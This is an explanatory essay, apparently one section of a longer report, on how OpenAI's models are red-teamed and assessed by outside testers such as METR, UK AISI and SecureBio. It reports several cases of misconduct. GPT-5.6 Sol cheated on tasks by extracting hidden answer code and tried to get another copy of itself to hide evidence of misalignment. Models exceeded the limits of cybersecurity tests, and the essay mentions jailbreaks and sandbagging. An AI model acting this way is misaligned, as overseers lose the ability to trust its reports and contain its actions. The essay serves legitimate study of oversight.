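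In a February 2024 letter to NIST, OpenAI wrote that it needs this second stage because red teaming alone does not show how likely a model is to produce harmful content or how severe the harm would be. Testers try to cover many risks rather than examine one in depth. Their examples can seed a larger collection, from which experts label a "golden set" for testing future models. OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024) summarises a talk in which Lama Ahmad called red teaming a measurement tool for tracking risks over time. Her description is consistent with the letter only if she was including the evaluations that OpenAI builds afterwards.

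The same letter describes a study that did try to measure a risk. OpenAI randomly divided biology experts and students into two groups and gave them tasks related to creating a biological threat. Both groups could use the internet and other existing sources, but only one could also use GPT-4. This design is much stronger than the GPT-4 testers' informal comparison with search engines, because the group without GPT-4 provides a baseline. OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage in finding information, too small to be conclusive. OpenAI could not say how dangerous a larger advantage would be, because researchers did not yet know how much extra information access would significantly increase the risk of an attack.

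## Can testers chosen by OpenAI act as an independent check?

Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment as one of four purposes of external red teaming, along with finding new risks, testing mitigations and adding expertise. A tester who isn't on OpenAI's staff has less reason to protect its products, but may still depend on the company for an invitation, a model to test, a fee and permission to publish. Critics have objected to the control this gives OpenAI, and the company has since changed some of its arrangements with outsiders.

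### Who picks the testers and the questions

OpenAI's staff decide what they want to know before they recruit anyone, so their own suspicions shape the red team. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used public reports and news stories to examine how such choices affect the results. They compared six exercises: OpenAI's for GPT-4, Microsoft's for Bing Chat, DeepMind's for its Gopher model, two by Anthropic, and a public event at the hacking conference DEF CON.

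Each team's makeup influenced which risks it explored. Crowdworkers and conference visitors, who typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, concentrated on harms that were quick to produce and may have left harder ones untested. Hand-picked experts had more time and went deeper, but whoever picked them could introduce a bias. The GPT-4 system card acknowledges such a bias, and inviting the general public would apparently have replaced it with another. Feffer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, which none of the six exercises tried. A crowd would get open-ended instructions and more resources, and experts would judge what it finds.

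Better recruitment would not fix the limits on red teaming that Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). They interviewed 26 people and observed three public red teaming events, and found that the public could only evaluate systems that companies had already built, with no direct say in systems still in development. They also argue that red teams should examine the organisation behind a model, because red teaming in other fields often uncovers organisational gaps that lead to failures. The sample questions in the appendix to OpenAI's white paper cover 16 areas of testing, but they all concern the model. None is about, for example, whether the people who approve a release have seen the test results.

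On selection, OpenAI says that outsiders can widen the areas its staff have chosen and reduce conflicts of interest. The white paper also says that external testing creates a conflict, because testers often have research interests or other stakes, and early access to a model can give them an unfair advantage in research or business. Ahmad and colleagues call this "picking early winners" and say it needs addressing, but they don't propose a remedy. The advantage probably also affects testers' candour, since those who benefit from early access have a reason to want another invitation.

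The white paper lists five other limitations:

- Findings may no longer apply once OpenAI updates the model.
- Campaigns take a lot of time and money, which smaller organisations may not have.
- Thinking like an attacker and handling harmful material can hurt testers, especially those from marginalised groups.
- A newly discovered jailbreak can help attackers if it becomes known.
- As models improve, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

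The need for specialist knowledge will make selection harder. If only a few hundred people can judge an answer in some branch of virology, OpenAI will have trouble finding one who is available and has no connection with the AI industry.

### Which version, and for how long

The Alignment Research Center had only limited access to GPT-4. Two years later, the main complaint was that testers had too little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The word "reckless" came from a current tester. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and its report covered testing by both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups.

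In one respect, less is lost than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests. The experts who tested GPT-4 each spent at most 40 hours on it, which fits into a working week. A week is too short, though, for the repeated rounds of testing and repair that GPT-4 went through. A very short test can still find a fault, but there may be no time to check whether the repair worked.

METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, had a similar complaint about the reasoning model o3, released that same month. It said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent software around the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher performance, so its result probably understated what o3 could do. It added that testing capabilities before release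 was not enough by itself to manage risk.

When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks OpenAI tracks and the level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards. This reply is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI had stopped caring about dangerous capabilities, but a weaker one to METR, because a threshold is only useful if testers have enough time to find out whether a model has crossed it.

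OpenAI has since published evidence that supports METR's concern. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and raising the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that the models were much less capable of such attacks. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

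### Who controls the findings

The Red Teaming Network's non-disclosure agreements protect trade secrets and keep dangerous findings from attackers, but they also limit what a tester can do if OpenAI doesn't seem to be listening. The best-known case is Nathan Labenz, whose company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer.

In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), Labenz says he received GPT-4 as a customer preview in August 2022 and asked whether there was a safety review he could join. By his account, he then spent two months on the red team, working 80 hours a week without pay. He counted about 30 participants, only half of whom were engaged. He says most had little skill in writing prompts and so underestimated the model. OpenAI later gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests, but it still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible.

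Labenz told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4, but that the company did not have the model under control and a more powerful successor might be too dangerous to release. He asked whether there were any set conditions for the release, and OpenAI would not tell him. After consulting friends in AI safety research, he spoke to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another red teamer told the company about the conversation. OpenAI then removed Labenz from the red team, saying it had heard that he was "talking to people outside of OpenAI".

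This is one person's account, and his longer version on the 80,000 Hours podcast is not independent confirmation. OpenAI also had a plausible reason to act, since by his own description he had discussed an unreleased model with friends outside the company. His conversation with the board member is harder to object to, because the board was responsible for overseeing OpenAI. He learned there that a director hadn't tried GPT-4, which prompting the model would not have revealed. Singh and colleagues want red teams to look for this kind of organisational gap.

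Labenz praised much of what OpenAI did afterwards and wrote that it had earned a lot of his trust. But he stayed silent for about a year, partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with the company. He described a prompt from his red team work that got GPT-4 to trick people into revealing information. It worked on every version until GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, which refused the original prompt but complied with a subtler one. He thought OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost but had chosen other priorities.

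A year later, in November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, protested by posting a tool online that let anyone use Sora. In an open letter, they said that OpenAI had invited them as early testers, red teamers and creative partners, but was using hundreds of artists for unpaid testing and publicity. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. OpenAI suspended access within hours and replied that participation was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to give feedback. This reply partly answers the complaint about unpaid work, but not the one about approval.

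Researchers who want to avoid such terms can test a product without an invitation, at some risk. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that AI companies' terms of service discourage honest safety research because a researcher who tries to produce harmful output may lose an account or face legal action. They asked companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow the usual rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and not to suspend their accounts. Such a safe harbour would let people test OpenAI's products without OpenAI choosing the testers or the questions, but it would not give them access to models before release or to versions without safeguards.

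METR's publication record suggests that uninvited testing is rare. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluation reports and marks three as having no company involvement. All three cover publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR produced every listed report on an OpenAI model in partnership with OpenAI.

Even a tester who can speak freely may have no influence over a release. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. They write that internal teams may never recommend withholding a model because of their conflicting interests, while external teams might recommend it but often lack the power to carry it out. However, they found their cases through public reports, and a company that abandoned a model after red teaming might never have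 announced it, so their sample was unlikely to include a withheld model. They have better support for their narrower complaint that it was often hard to tell whether companies had dealt with the risks, because the companies published so little about their fixes.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater". Ahmad and colleagues come close to agreeing in the white paper, where they write that red teaming is no panacea and that it needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". In other words, someone other than OpenAI should decide how much risk is too much, and there should be consequences when testers find that much.

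### The turn to third-party assessments

In a third-party assessment, unlike a red teaming campaign, an outside organisation applies its own methods and reports its own conclusions. OpenAI has used such organisations since GPT-4 but first explained the terms at length in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work autonomously, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Assessors received early checkpoints and, where needed, versions with fewer mitigations. Some could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

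These arrangements partly answer the objection about selection. OpenAI still chooses whom to work with, but METR and UK AISI bring their own tests and have reputations that don't depend on one developer. However, OpenAI can still influence the details of a test. The playbook reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many requests) for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. It worked on all the malicious requests in the test, which OpenAI had supplied.

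OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors, including METR, decline payment for their evaluations, though METR accepts free access and tokens. This removes the most obvious financial conflict, but METR still depends on OpenAI for access to its unreleased models, which it cannot get elsewhere.

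The terms on publication are stricter. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released with its 2025 account require assessors to get written approval before publishing research. Confidential material includes unreleased models, their outputs and anything the assessor discovers by using them. The published approval clause doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, except those covering trade secrets.

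Some of the most informative tests use versions of a model that are never released, such as those without safeguards. Releasing the ordinary product does not automatically allow an assessor to publish results from those versions.

METR (2026) says that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it evaluated in June. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. OpenAI's lawyers had also reviewed METR's GPT-5 report in August 2025, which Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* describes as a departure from METR's normal practice. METR's good experience is evidence of how OpenAI used its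 power on this occasion, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a damning report, and the public might never see one that OpenAI blocked.

METR had much better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than the Alignment Research Center had to GPT-4. It could use the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought. Even so, METR could not reliably estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model can complete it half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

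| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

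METR also relied on OpenAI to tell it about misconduct seen inside the company, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents. But it warned that future models might look better behaved because they had learned to avoid detection, and that no conventional pre-release test could rule this out. An assessor would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. METR has since proposed that developers let it analyse their internal incidents and whether their own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing.

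OpenAI's May 2026 playbook deals mainly with the quality of tests. It asks assessors to state what claim a test supports, which model version and safeguards they used, how much computing power they allowed, and how they checked whether the model cheated or deliberately underperformed. This information would make a rushed test easier to recognise. The playbook does not address who may approve or block a report, and it lets security and confidentiality concerns limit the disclosures it recommends.

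In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its approach to third-party testing after its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside testers. The review was to cover requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, the isolation and monitoring of test systems, and the reporting of incidents. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation. Testers ask for internet access and disabled safeguards because these make a test more realistic or reveal more about what the model can do, but they also make the test more dangerous.

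Deep access continued after the announcement, at least in biology. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one outside assessment of the model. The biosecurity organisation received access on 26 October and tested several versions, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. It delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November.

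SecureBio found that an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when OpenAI switched off the separate software that filters such requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would have had some protection anyway, but the update also protected them if the filter failed. It is less clear whether the updated model would refuse other kinds of dangerous requests.

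SecureBio had 18 days between getting access and the final report, far fewer than GPT-4's six months, but that was enough to find a fault, get a new version and test it again. Other organisations have examined recent models too. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that UK AISI has also tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking abilities. UK AISI is a government institute that doesn't need OpenAI's money, so it is more independent than a paid contractor.

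OpenAI has made less progress on accountability. Its best example comes from gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. Outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them for harm. OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers can judge its response. Feffer and colleagues found such responses difficult to judge in the cases they studied.

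OpenAI still sets the thresholds and decides what to do with a finding. When METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of a "Critical" capability for AI self-improvement, it used a definition from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR called the evaluation "an excellent step forward" but told readers not to mistake it for "robust formal oversight".
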